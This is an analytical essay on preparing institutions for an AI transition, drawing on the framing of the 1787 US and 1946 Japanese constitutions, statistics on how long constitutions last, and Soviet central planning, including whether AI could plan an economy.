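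They believe these measures would cost companies very little. For example, an earlier American reporting proposal would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They would, however, spend almost unlimited public money and political effort, because they think a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

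That reasoning doesn't help governments choose among measures, since so many of them have a 5 per cent chance of helping. It also treats money as the main constraint, although skilled people and political attention are scarcer. Watney expects a shortage of suitable people, rather than funds, to limit the philanthropic work he is planning. A more modest version of the case is easier to accept. Watney estimates that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need only about $84 million a year to do its part of the government's existing AI plan.

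#### What a government might do with more options

A government that has built up its powers may be tempted to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, especially the danger that leaders might use their control over AI to entrench themselves, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite, as a warning, a dispute between the United States Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that a government might need to take the same steps quickly in a real emergency.

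One of their answers is to require governments to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but these systems would face the same disputed cases as an army loyal to democracy. They also rely on oversight by elected bodies, which works only while those bodies remain independent of the people they oversee. Because both safeguards can fail, giving a government more options does not always give its citizens more.

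Under radical optionality, foresight and reform would develop together, rather than in the order the original argument proposed. A new testing agency or a law protecting whistleblowers is already a small institutional redesign, and governments would make it to improve their foresight. Each reform would then give them better information for the next. The approach works best for overseeing AI developers. It helps much less with deciding how to share income without wages or whether digital minds should vote, where better information wouldn't remove the disagreement about values.

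Governments may also have to move before they feel ready. Watney points out that major legislation tends to come in bursts after a shock. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created NASA, the military research agency now called DARPA and a large programme to support education. He expects at least one comparable moment for AI and wants well-tested proposals, with legal text, to be ready for it. Otherwise, he warns, legislators will choose from whatever is available, including rules the industry has written for itself.

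## Two constitutions written by small groups: Philadelphia 1787 and Tokyo 1946

In Philadelphia in 1787 and in Tokyo in 1946, groups of a few dozen people wrote national constitutions soon after a crisis. The American Congress could no longer pay its debts, and Japan had surrendered in the Second World War. Neither group invited the public to take part in the drafting, unlike later drafters in Iceland and Chile. Both constitutions are still in force, although about half of all national constitutions last less than twenty years.

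### What the Philadelphia delegates had to work with

The Philadelphia Convention met to repair the Articles of Confederation, which had governed the union of thirteen former British colonies since 1781. Under the Articles, Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax anyone, and the states paid only part of what it asked for. Any amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. Rhode Island's refusal stopped a proposed import duty in 1782, and New York later blocked a revised version. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in the winter of 1786–87, Congress failed to raise troops in time, and wealthy Bostonians lent the state money for a force of its own.

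James Madison of Virginia prepared for the Convention by studying earlier confederacies, including the Achaean League of ancient Greece, the Swiss cantons and the Dutch Republic. He concluded that leagues were weak when they relied on their members to carry out common decisions, because members ignored decisions they disliked and foreign powers could set them against one another. He therefore thought the central government needed power over individuals, with its own taxes and courts. His ideas shaped the Virginia Plan, which gave the delegates a text to debate in their first week.

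The delegates could also draw on experience from their own states. Eleven states had written new constitutions since 1776. Pennsylvania had a single legislative chamber and a weak executive, while Massachusetts had two chambers, an elected governor with a veto, and independent courts. Many delegates had served under one of these constitutions and knew its faults. The states had in effect run several trials at once, which provided some of the evidence Popper wanted reformers to gather before attempting anything larger.

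### How the delegates agreed on a text

The Convention sat from 25 May to 17 September. Fifty-five delegates from twelve states attended at some point, and Rhode Island sent nobody. Early on, the delegates agreed to keep their debates secret and to allow any vote to be reopened. The official journal recorded how each state voted but not how each delegate did. A delegate could therefore test an idea or change his mind without defending himself at home, but the public had no chance to object until the text was finished.

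Committees handled the questions that the full Convention could not settle. Delegates from large states wanted seats in Congress to depend on population, while those from small states wanted an equal number for each state. A committee with one member from each state proposed allocating seats by population in the House of Representatives and equally in the Senate, and the Convention accepted this in July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. Five delegates then turned the Convention's resolutions into a full draft in less than two weeks. Another committee worked out how to elect a president. In September, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wrote most of the final wording for a committee on style, and thirty-nine delegates signed the Constitution.

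### Why nine states were enough

Congress had authorised the Convention only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and under the Articles a single state could veto the result. Nobody could force an unwilling state to accept it, since Congress had only a few hundred soldiers and the states controlled their own militias. The delegates therefore wrote into the Constitution that it would take effect once nine states ratified it, but only among the states that had done so. In each state, a specially elected convention would decide, because the state legislatures stood to lose power and might refuse.

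Requiring approval from nine states instead of all thirteen made ratification much easier. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving, the chance that all thirteen would approve would be about 25 per cent (0.9 to the power of 13), while the chance that at least nine would approve would be more than 99 per cent.

The states' decisions influenced one another, which also helped supporters of the Constitution. As more states joined, the remaining ones had to consider what would happen to them outside the union. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Virginia followed four days later by 89 votes to 79, and New York in July by 30 to 27. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by two votes after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

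Supporters of the Constitution also had to make concessions. In Massachusetts they won by 187 votes to 168 after agreeing to recommend amendments, and demand for such changes led to the Bill of Rights in 1791. Most voters for the ratifying conventions were white men. Enslaved people, Native Americans and nearly all women had no part in the decision.

### Parties and the tie of 1800

Many delegates feared political factions. The New Republic argues that they therefore failed to plan for the part that factions inevitably play in a democracy. Madison expected a large republic to contain so many competing interests that no single faction could easily dominate. But national parties formed within a few years, and Madison helped lead one.

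The parties exposed a fault in the method of electing the president. Each member of the Electoral College voted for two people without saying which of them should be president. The person with the most votes became president, if a majority of electors had voted for them, and the runner-up became vice-president. This could work if electors judged candidates individually, but if a party's electors all voted for the same two people, those two tied.

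In 1800 electors did not vote separately for president and vice-president, and Thomas Jefferson and his intended vice-president, Aaron Burr, tied with 73 votes each. The House of Representatives had to choose between them, with one vote for each state, and many members came from the party that had just lost. It took 36 ballots over a week, while the governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia prepared to call out their militias if the House set the result aside. The Twelfth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1804, required separate votes for the two offices. Almost nobody had a reason to defend the original rule, and replacing it took a little over three years.

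### Slavery and the Civil War

The delegates understood that slavery divided them. Madison told the Convention that the deepest conflict of interest lay between states with many slaves and states with few, not between large and small states. George Mason, a Virginian who owned slaves, warned that slavery would bring national calamities. But South Carolina and Georgia threatened to stay out of the union if the others restricted slavery too much, and most delegates thought the union justified the concession.

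The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House. A state with 300,000 free inhabitants and 200,000 enslaved ones therefore had the same representation as a free state with 420,000 inhabitants, although the enslaved people could not vote. *The Constitution's Bicentennial* (Marshall, 1987) describes a further bargain, in which New England secured broad federal power over commerce and the southern states secured the right to keep importing slaves until at least 1808. Morris denounced the three-fifths rule in the debates, then accepted it and wrote the Constitution's final text.

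Amending the Constitution was not a practical way to abolish slavery. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states, so even all 18 free states together would have needed the support of seven slave states. Slavery ended after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Eight of the 27 states whose votes ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865 were former Confederate states whose earlier governments had been defeated by Union forces.

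In a speech for the Constitution's two-hundredth anniversary, Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, called the original government "defective from the start" and said he did not find the framers' foresight particularly profound. He credited later freedoms to people who refused to accept the framers' ideas of liberty and equality. He argued that the Union survived the Civil War but the Constitution did not, because the Fourteenth Amendment replaced it with equal protection of the laws. Reynolds (1987), who led the Justice Department's civil rights division, replied in a speech later that month and agreed that the original document had flaws.

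Marshall expected people to defend the Constitution as a product of its time. This defence has some force, since a convention that insisted on abolition might have produced two countries, one of them free to keep slavery indefinitely. But delegates themselves warned of the danger, and the convention reached agreement partly by accepting harm to people who had no part in the negotiations.

### Nine days in Tokyo

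General Douglas MacArthur ran the Allied occupation of Japan as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP). His headquarters, GHQ, first left it to the Japanese government to revise the Meiji Constitution of 1889, under which the emperor was sovereign. A committee under the minister Joji Matsumoto proposed only cautious changes. For example, the emperor would become "supreme and inviolable" instead of "sacred and inviolable", according to the National Diet Library's *Outline of the Matsumoto Draft submitted to SCAP*.

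On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published one of the committee's drafts and criticised it as too conservative. MacArthur also had reason to hurry, because the Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied countries, would begin work on 26 February and limit his authority over the constitution. General Courtney Whitney, head of GHQ's Government Section, told MacArthur that he was free to act until the Commission set a policy, according to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*. On 3 February MacArthur gave Whitney three principles: keep the emperor within constitutional limits, renounce war and end Japan's feudal system.

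About two dozen people in the Government Section began drafting in secret the next day. Several were lawyers, but none specialised in constitutional law. Eight committees each took a subject, such as the legislature or the executive, and a steering committee combined their work into 92 articles, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*. Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Tokyo, borrowed foreign constitutions from the city's libraries and drafted articles on women's rights. MacArthur saw the draft on 10 February and gave it his full approval on 12 February, nine days after issuing his principles.

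The drafters had earlier proposals to draw on. The American government had sent MacArthur its suggestions for constitutional reform in January. The Constitution Investigation Association, a private group of Japanese scholars and writers, had published an outline in December that drew on democratic proposals from the 1880s. In a memorandum, Milo Rowell of the Government Section called the group's proposal "democratic and acceptable" and praised its provisions for popular sovereignty. The National Diet Library's *Rowell "Comments on Constitutional revision proposed by private group"* explains that researchers learned how strongly the proposal had influenced the GHQ draft only when they found Rowell's memorandum in 1959.

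MacArthur also ordered the deletion of a clause in the first version that would have prohibited any future amendment limiting the freedoms in the constitution. The clause had divided the drafters. Without it, later generations could change even their most basic rights by the ordinary amendment procedure.

### What Japanese officials and the Diet changed

On 13 February Whitney told Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, that Matsumoto's draft was unacceptable and handed them the American one. They had expected to discuss their own proposal. Whitney suggested that accepting the new draft would make the emperor's position safer, at a time when some Allied countries wanted to try him for war crimes. Matsumoto asked GHQ to reconsider, but Whitney refused and demanded an answer by 20 February, according to the National Diet Library. The Cabinet agreed on 22 February.

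Japanese officials then had to turn the American text into a workable Japanese constitution. Matsumoto relied on Toshio Irie and Tatsuo Sato of the Bureau of Legislation, which drafted laws for the Cabinet. Sato and the Government Section worked through the night of 4 March and finished a joint version the following afternoon. During the negotiations the Japanese side won a second parliamentary chamber, which the American draft had left out. The Japanese government published the outline on 6 March as its own proposal, and even the American government in Washington was surprised.

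The Diet, Japan's parliament, took longer. Women could vote for the first time in the general election of 10 April. MacArthur had refused a request from the Far Eastern Commission to delay the election so that people could consider the draft. The new House of Representatives received the bill in June. A subcommittee discussed it in private for almost four weeks and agreed on a version that all the parties represented on it accepted, according to the National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet*. The House approved it by 421 votes to 8.

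The House stated popular sovereignty more clearly and required the prime minister to be a member of the Diet. It also added a guarantee of minimum living standards, which the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* calls a right to life. A similar guarantee had appeared in the private group's outline. In Article 9, which renounces war and says that Japan will never maintain armed forces, the House inserted "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" before the ban on forces. Some lawyers have since read this as allowing forces for self-defence. The upper chamber, the House of Peers, added a requirement that ministers be civilians after pressure from the Allies.

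The emperor promulgated the constitution on 3 November 1946, and it took effect six months later. Its critics often say that the Americans imposed it. *Three Popular Misconceptions About Japanese Constitution* rejects this description. Japanese writers had already proposed many of its ideas, newspapers had called for more reform than the government offered, and elected politicians made real changes to the draft. But the Cabinet had accepted the draft under pressure during the occupation, and the occupation's censors stopped newspapers from discussing GHQ's part in writing it. The evidence supports the paper better on the constitution's content than on how Japan came to adopt it.

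### Why Japan's constitution has lasted

Japan had still never amended its constitution by 3 November 2026, the eightieth anniversary of its promulgation. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members in each chamber and then a majority in a referendum. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, won more than two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026, but *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026) reports that they lacked even a majority in the upper house. They also disagreed about Article 9. The LDP would keep its wording and add a mention of the armed forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the article's ban on such forces, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

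The constitution's long survival does not show that the public has always supported it. In a famous poll from May 1946, 70 per cent supported renouncing war, but *Constitutional Stability in Japan Not Due to Popular Approval* (2019) points out that 39 per cent of the respondents were university graduates and only 13 per cent were women. It also cites the political scientist Shirō Sakaiya, who studied more than 1,200 polls and found that the Japanese had never regarded the constitution as untouchable. He attributed the absence of amendments to the two-thirds rule. The article argues that this is probably not the whole explanation, since one comparison of 36 democracies rates six other constitutions as equally hard to amend, and all six have been amended many times.

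Another explanation is that the text is short. *The Unique Framework of Japan's Constitution, 70 Years Since Enactment* (McElwain 2017) reports that it has 4,988 words, while the average constitution has about 21,000. *Amending the Constitution*, also by McElwain, finds that it covers 17 of 26 common human rights but fewer than half of 30 common political institutions. The Diet can settle many of the missing details by ordinary law, without an amendment, as it did when it replaced the system for electing the lower house in 1994.

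Japan has kept its constitution unchanged partly by allowing government practice to move away from what the text seems to say. The drafters planned for a disarmed Japan, but when the Korean War began in 1950, MacArthur himself ordered the creation of a police reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. In 2014 the Cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to allow Japan to help defend an ally in limited circumstances. Japanese courts have seldom intervened. *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) found that voters broadly favoured stronger defences but disagreed with the ruling party about the need to amend Article 9.

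#### Occupation, land reform and the bureaucracy

The occupation explains how such a radical text passed. The Japanese army had demobilised, American troops controlled the country, and the Cabinet feared for the emperor. But the occupation ended in 1952, and constitutions written under foreign occupation usually don't last long. The LDP has wanted revision since its founding in 1955 and has governed for most of the time since, but for decades opposition parties held enough seats to block an amendment. An alliance with the United States also made Article 9 easier to keep, because American forces provided much of Japan's defence.

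Land reform probably made the new order more secure, although we can't know what would have happened without it. Under a law of October 1946, the government bought farmland from landlords and sold it cheaply to their tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from almost half to about a tenth by 1950. Millions of farmers gained property they would not want to lose, and landlords lost wealth and local power they could have used to resist reform. Many of the new owners became conservative voters, which may have helped political stability more than it helped the constitution, since the conservative party wanted to revise it.

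GHQ governed largely through Japanese ministries, which kept most of their staff. Officials who knew the law could translate American ideas into statutes, collect taxes and carry out the land reform across the country. Japan also adopted the new constitution as an amendment to the Meiji Constitution, following the procedure set out there, so courts and ministries went on working without a legal break. But relying on the ministries left considerable power with officials who had served the previous regime.

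### How long national constitutions last

The best-known statistics on how long constitutions last come from the political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg. Their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), reports that half last more than nineteen years. The publisher's description says nine, which is probably a misprint, since other accounts of their research also report a median of nineteen. The average is about 17 years. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), from the University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, reported averages of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America.

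These figures depend on how researchers treat constitutions that are still in force. Suppose that three constitutions ended after 2, 8 and 20 years, and two more are still going at the ages of 15 and 60. The median for the three that ended is 8 years, but this ignores the survivors. A survival analysis asks what share of the constitutions old enough to face each risk got past it:

- four of five got past year 2;
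- three of four got past year 8;
- one of two got past year 20, since the constitution aged 15 has not reached that point.

Multiplying these shares gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3. The estimated chance of survival is 60 per cent until year 20 and then falls below half, so the median survival time is 20 years.

If a constitution with a median survival time of nineteen years had the same risk of failing every year, that risk would be about 3.6 per cent, and it would have roughly a 1 in 18 chance of lasting as long as Japan's has so far. In reality, many constitutions fail very early. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted 100 years.

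Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that wars and political crises make a constitution more likely to fall. They also regard ambitious leaders as a major threat. In their book, they associate longer constitutional lives with wide participation in making and approving the text, detailed provisions, and fairly easy amendment. Ginsburg and Melton think easy amendment helped Norway's constitution survive for 200 years.

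The American and Japanese constitutions fit this pattern badly. Both are short, and small groups wrote them in secret. One study ranks the American Constitution as the hardest to amend among those of 32 countries, and Japan has never used its amendment procedure. Two exceptions don't refute an average, but they show that the three features are a poor guide to how long a single constitution will last.

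The features also may not cause constitutions to survive, since a country with strong parties and little violence may find it easier both to consult widely and to keep its constitution. Researchers can allow for such differences only if they can measure them. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the original model because little was known about the effects of long-term factors such as geography and historical legacies.

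A few countries can also have a large effect on the average. Nardi (2009), in *Book Review*, suspects that the typical lifespan would be somewhat longer without Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which have replaced their constitutions very often. If one country has had twenty constitutions lasting five years each and another has had one lasting a century, the average constitution has lasted 9.5 years, although both countries have had a century of constitutional government.

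Finally, the statistics measure how long a text stays in force, which may be a poor guide to whether it works or deserves to last. In them, the American Constitution counts as one continuous document since 1789, but Marshall thought the original did not survive the Civil War. The original had protected slavery for more than seventy years by then.

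## Soviet central planning and the limits of economic forecasting

Soviet leaders abolished most private property in land and industry, replaced most markets with a state plan, and gave the economy new aims. They attempted much more than the Philadelphia delegates, who left farms and workshops to their owners, or the reformers in occupied Japan, who transferred land from one group of private owners to another. The Soviet system lasted about sixty years and remains the largest attempt to run a modern economy through forecasts and commands.

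### New institutions and new aims

The Bolsheviks, the communist party that seized power in Russia in 1917, had no detailed design for a socialist economy. Karl Marx had written at length about capitalism but very little about what should replace it. Lenin expected managing the economy to become mostly accounting, simple enough for anyone who could read and write. His government took over the banks, the land and the factories, and seized grain from peasants during the civil war. Output collapsed, and in 1921 Lenin allowed private trade again. That year the government also founded Gosplan, the State Planning Committee.

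Joseph Stalin ended this mixed economy with the first five-year plan, which began in 1928. The state now told nearly every factory what to make, where to get its materials and what to charge. Peasants had to join collective farms, which delivered grain to the state at low prices. Firms had previously survived by making things that people would pay for, but managers now succeeded by fulfilling the plan, which put heavy industry and weapons ahead of consumer goods. The official long-term goal was communism, under which goods would be so abundant that people would not need money.

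Soviet central planning required very few people's agreement. The Politburo, the party's small ruling committee, made the main decisions, and Stalin dominated it by 1929. Nobody asked for the consent of the peasants, who made up about four-fifths of the population. When many resisted, the police deported about 1.8 million people in two years. The new institutions were largely in place after five years. The leaders could change any target, and often did, but nobody outside the leadership could remove them if the plan went wrong.

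### How Gosplan balanced steel and coal

Gosplan worked with material balances. For each important product, its staff drew up a table with supplies on one side (output, stocks and imports) and uses on the other (other industries, households, the army and exports). If uses exceeded supplies, they ordered more output or cut one of the uses. But every correction to one table unbalanced several others.

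Two goods are enough to show why. Suppose that a tonne of steel needs 0.5 tonnes of coal, a tonne of coal needs 0.1 tonnes of steel for pit props and tools, and planners want 100 tonnes of each for final use, meaning use outside these two industries. Total output has to cover both final use and the other industry's needs:

steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 100 + 0.5 × steel

Substituting the second equation into the first gives steel = 110 + 0.05 × steel, so steel is 110 ÷ 0.95 = 115.8 tonnes and coal is 157.9 tonnes. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) gives the general formula, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, as x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where x is the list of total outputs, I is the identity matrix, A is the table of what each industry needs from the others, and d is the list of final uses.

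A planner without this formula can work in rounds. The first round adds the coal needed for 100 tonnes of steel and the steel needed for 100 tonnes of coal. The second adds the inputs for those extra amounts, and so on.

| Needs the planner counts | Steel ordered | Coal ordered | Steel left for final use | Coal left for final use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final use only | 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| One round of inputs | 110 | 150 | 95 | 95 |
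| Two rounds | 115 | 155 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| Three rounds | 115.5 | 157.5 | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| Consistent plan | 115.8 | 157.9 | 100 | 100 |

A planner who stops after one round is 5 tonnes short of each good, and these shortages can cause larger ones. Suppose the power stations still receive their 100 tonnes of coal. The steelworks then get 50 tonnes of coal instead of 55, which cuts their output from 110 tonnes of steel to 100. The mines take 15 tonnes of that steel, leaving 85 for final use. If the planner instead sends all 100 tonnes to the arms factories, the mines get none and have to stop.

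With two goods, three rounds of correction almost solve the problem. In a simulated economy of 150 industries that Fernández Salguero analyses, each round would leave roughly 55 per cent of the previous error, so an error would take about eight rounds to fall below 1 per cent of its original size. Gosplan eventually kept balances for some 2,000 products, and its planners, working by hand, could seldom follow a change through more than a few rounds. They dealt with shortages by cutting supplies to low-priority users, usually makers of consumer goods, or by telling factories to use less material. For most products they started from last year's output and added a few per cent, which kept the tables manageable but carried old mistakes forward.

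### Industrial growth and famine

Heavy industry grew quickly. Between 1928 and 1940, coal output rose from about 36 million to 166 million tonnes a year and steel from 4 million to 18 million. But the planners predicted this growth badly. They aimed for 10 million tonnes of pig iron by the end of the first plan and then raised the target to 17 million. Output in 1932, when the plan ended, was about 6 million.

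Growth in industry as a whole is harder to measure. Official figures show about 17 per cent a year from 1928 to 1940, while many independent estimates are nearer 10 per cent. Official statisticians often valued new products at high initial prices, so some of the reported growth was inflation.

Collectivization was a disaster. The first plan had expected roughly a fifth of peasant households to join collective farms within five years, but by March 1930 officials had enrolled more than half. Many peasants killed their animals to avoid handing them over, and by 1933 the country had lost nearly half its cattle. The state then based its grain demands on harvest estimates that were far too high, and it exported about 1.8 million tonnes of grain in 1932 while people went hungry.

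Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 mostly range from about 5.5 million to 8.7 million. Ukraine lost perhaps 3.5 to 5 million people and Kazakhstan around 1.5 million. The figures are uncertain because many deaths went unrecorded and demographers have to estimate how many people would have died in normal years. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended to destroy Ukrainians as a nation. But he received reports of starvation while officials kept taking grain, and in January 1933 the leadership stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food.

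Planners had projected a population of about 180 million for 1937, but the census that year counted 162 million. The government suppressed the results and arrested the people in charge of the count, which taught its statisticians that accurate reports could be dangerous.

Economists still argue about whether the country needed these policies to industrialise. Some believe Soviet factories could not otherwise have armed the country against Germany in 1941. Others think the mixed economy of the 1920s could have reached similar output without the famine. The growth figures can't settle this, because nobody can observe the alternative.

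### The calculation debate

Before Gosplan existed, economists were already arguing about whether central planning could work. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the debate to Vienna after the First World War, where Otto Neurath claimed that wartime controls had shown central planning to be feasible and that money might become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that planners would have no way to compare costs. Planners choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one can list the materials and hours each needs, but they can't add tonnes to hours without prices. Mises argued that steel and machinery get meaningful prices only when private owners buy and sell them.

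In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error. Suppose the board sets the price of coal at 10 roubles a tonne, and factories ask for 160 tonnes while the mines offer 150. The board raises the price to 11 and sees whether the gap closes. State managers would treat the price as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. The board could tell from shortages and surpluses which prices to change, so it would not need to solve thousands of equations.

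Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that a central planning board could never collect the information it needed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain that he meant local and fleeting facts, such as a half-empty lorry or some spare stock, and skills that people cannot easily put into words. A price lets people act on such facts without explaining them to anyone.

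The debate combined three problems that need different solutions: computing a consistent plan, obtaining truthful information, and motivating people to carry the plan out. The calculation in the steel and coal example solves only the first. Suppose the steelworks want spare coal in case a delivery is late, so they report needing 0.6 tonnes per tonne of steel instead of the true 0.5. The formula now gives 117.0 tonnes of steel and 170.2 of coal. The arithmetic is correct, but the mines dig about 12 extra tonnes of coal, and the steelworks keep nearly all of it as a hidden reserve.

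Managers also had reasons to produce less than they could. Suppose a factory can make 120 machines, and its manager earns a bonus for meeting a target of 100. If the factory makes 120, next year's target may be 120, and one late delivery could then cost the manager the bonus. The manager is safer making 102 and claiming that this is the limit. Soviet planners knew about this habit and set higher targets to allow for it, which gave honest managers a reason to hide capacity too.

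### Kantorovich's linear programming

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich made the greatest advance on the computing problem. In 1939, while helping a plywood enterprise divide work among its machines, he developed linear programming, a method for getting the most value from limited resources when every relationship is proportional.

Suppose a workshop has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 days of labour. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and 1 day, and planners value it at 3 points. A plough takes 1 tonne and 1 day, and they value it at 2 points. The best plan is 20 tractors and 60 ploughs, which uses all the steel and labour and is worth 180 points. With one more tonne of steel, the workshop could make 21 tractors and 59 ploughs, worth 181 points, so an extra tonne of steel is worth 1 point. An extra day of labour is also worth 1 point.

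The values of steel and labour work like prices. If a tonne of steel and a day of labour are each valued at 1 point, a tractor costs 3 points to make and a plough 2, exactly what they are worth. A stove that needed 2 tonnes and 1 day but was worth only 2.5 points would lose half a point, so a manager who knew the prices would reject it without having to ask the planners. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) calls it ironic that economists generally credit a Soviet planner's mathematics with showing that decentralised production is the most efficient.

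Kantorovich had thus answered part of Mises's objection by showing that planners could calculate meaningful prices without private owners. But the method needs accurate figures for what each process uses, and someone has to decide what each product is worth, such as 3 points for a tractor. Orthodox Marxist economists distrusted his prices because they did not come from labour alone. Soviet enterprises made some use of the method, and Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* reports immediate gains for local centres and industries.

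### Why OGAS was not built

By 1960, about 3 million officials were trying to keep track of the Soviet economy, according to Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*. One forecast held that meeting future growth targets would require a bureaucracy as large as the entire working population within 20 years. Computers seemed to offer a way out. In October 1961 a group of scientists published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which proposed a national network of computer centres to process economic data and suggest improvements. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies.)

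Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, suggested using military computers for economic planning in peacetime. Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, says the armed forces disliked combining military and civilian work. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov then designed a civilian network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. Under his plan, a centre in Moscow would exchange data with up to 200 regional centres and about 20,000 local ones, and electronic payments would eventually replace cash. Reynolds puts its cost at 20 billion roubles over 30 years, with 300,000 operators, though other accounts say Glushkov expected to need at least 100 billion.

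The OGAS plan reached the Politburo in 1970. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised support but did not attend. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, persuaded those present to install computers at important sites but not link them. The 1971 party congress still endorsed OGAS in principle, but the full network never received the money or authority it needed.

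Rivalry inside the state was a major reason the Soviet computer network failed. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, describes how Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration competed for control of an earlier version of the network. Ministries also feared losing staff and influence if the system worked. The state claimed to have replaced competition with a common plan, but it could not get its own ministries to share data. Benjamin Peters, whose book on the Soviet networks draws on archives in Moscow, blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. The first US network succeeded partly because government agencies, the military and universities cooperated.

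Because nobody built OGAS, its failure doesn't show whether a computerised plan would have worked. Reynolds doubts that the mainframes of the time could have handled so much data. The computers that enterprises did receive are better evidence. The government expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing between 1966 and 1985, but by the end of 1985 enterprises had only 3,672 computerised management systems, which covered fewer than a tenth of all enterprises. Most only did accounts. The equipment was slow and unreliable, and installing it could disrupt production enough to endanger a manager's targets. The CIA study adds that even a system that worked would threaten managers' ability to control and manipulate information. Managers would therefore still have had a reason to resist if the machines had been better.

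### Stagnation and collapse

The Soviet planned economy grew well for two decades after the Second World War and then slowed. Widely used Western estimates put annual growth in national output at about 5.7 per cent in the 1950s, 5.2 per cent in the 1960s, 3.7 per cent in the early 1970s and 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Official figures show national income growing about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985, or 8.2 per cent a year, but in 1987 the Soviet economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin estimated that it had grown only six or seven times, or about 3.3 per cent a year. Planners had been setting targets using data that might have overstated growth since 1928 by a factor of more than ten.

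Planning had worked best when the state could move peasants into factories and copy foreign technology. It was worse at finding new products or using existing workers and machines better. A factory that stopped production to try a new method risked missing its target, and no competitor would overtake it if it didn't try.

Soviet leaders revised their planning institutions several times. Nikita Khrushchev moved much of industrial planning to regional councils in 1957, and his successors moved it back in 1965. Kosygin's reform that year gave profits a larger role, but ministries soon regained most of their control. From 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev gave enterprises more freedom while keeping most prices fixed. His reforms weakened the plan before working markets could replace it, and by 1990 output was falling.

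The government closed Gosplan in April 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Russia then quickly freed most prices and sold much of its industry. Central planning explains much of the stagnation but not all of the collapse. Oil prices had fallen sharply in 1986, the army was expensive, and several republics wanted independence. The governments of Cuba and North Korea survived despite severe problems in their own planned economies.

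### Whether AI could plan an economy

Megger (2025) reports in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems* that modern advocates of planning blame the Soviet failure largely on a shortage of computing power. If they are right, AI would remove the main obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI also weakens Hayek's argument that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among many people. Models can learn an expert's unspoken skills from recordings and transcripts, and a distant head office can learn from sales data what only a shopkeeper used to know.

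They build a model of who should own assets such as shops, a headquarters or the local managers. Let λ be the factor by which joint control multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the share of that return a manager could achieve without headquarters. Ownership gives managers a reason to make an effort, so a high α favours leaving the shops with them. If there are N shops and headquarters can process information about only K of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

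λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 shops and α at 0.2, the result depends heavily on K:

| Shops that headquarters can process | λ that guarantees central ownership is better |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 12.0 |
| 50 | above 2.4 |
| 100 | above 1.2 |

If AI raised headquarters' capacity from 10 shops to 100, a modest benefit from coordination would be enough to make central ownership worthwhile. The formula assumes that a manager's local knowledge can be transferred to headquarters. Where it can't, local ownership is better in the model, which is consistent with Hayek's view.

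Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that companies already seem to be moving this way. Since the late 1980s, Walmart's head office has used a satellite network to follow sales in every shop and decide what each one stocks. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. But Walmart plans inside a market, where it can compare its costs with other firms' prices and loses customers when it plans badly. Its success shows that one organisation can plan on a huge scale, but not that a planner could do so without market prices or rivals.

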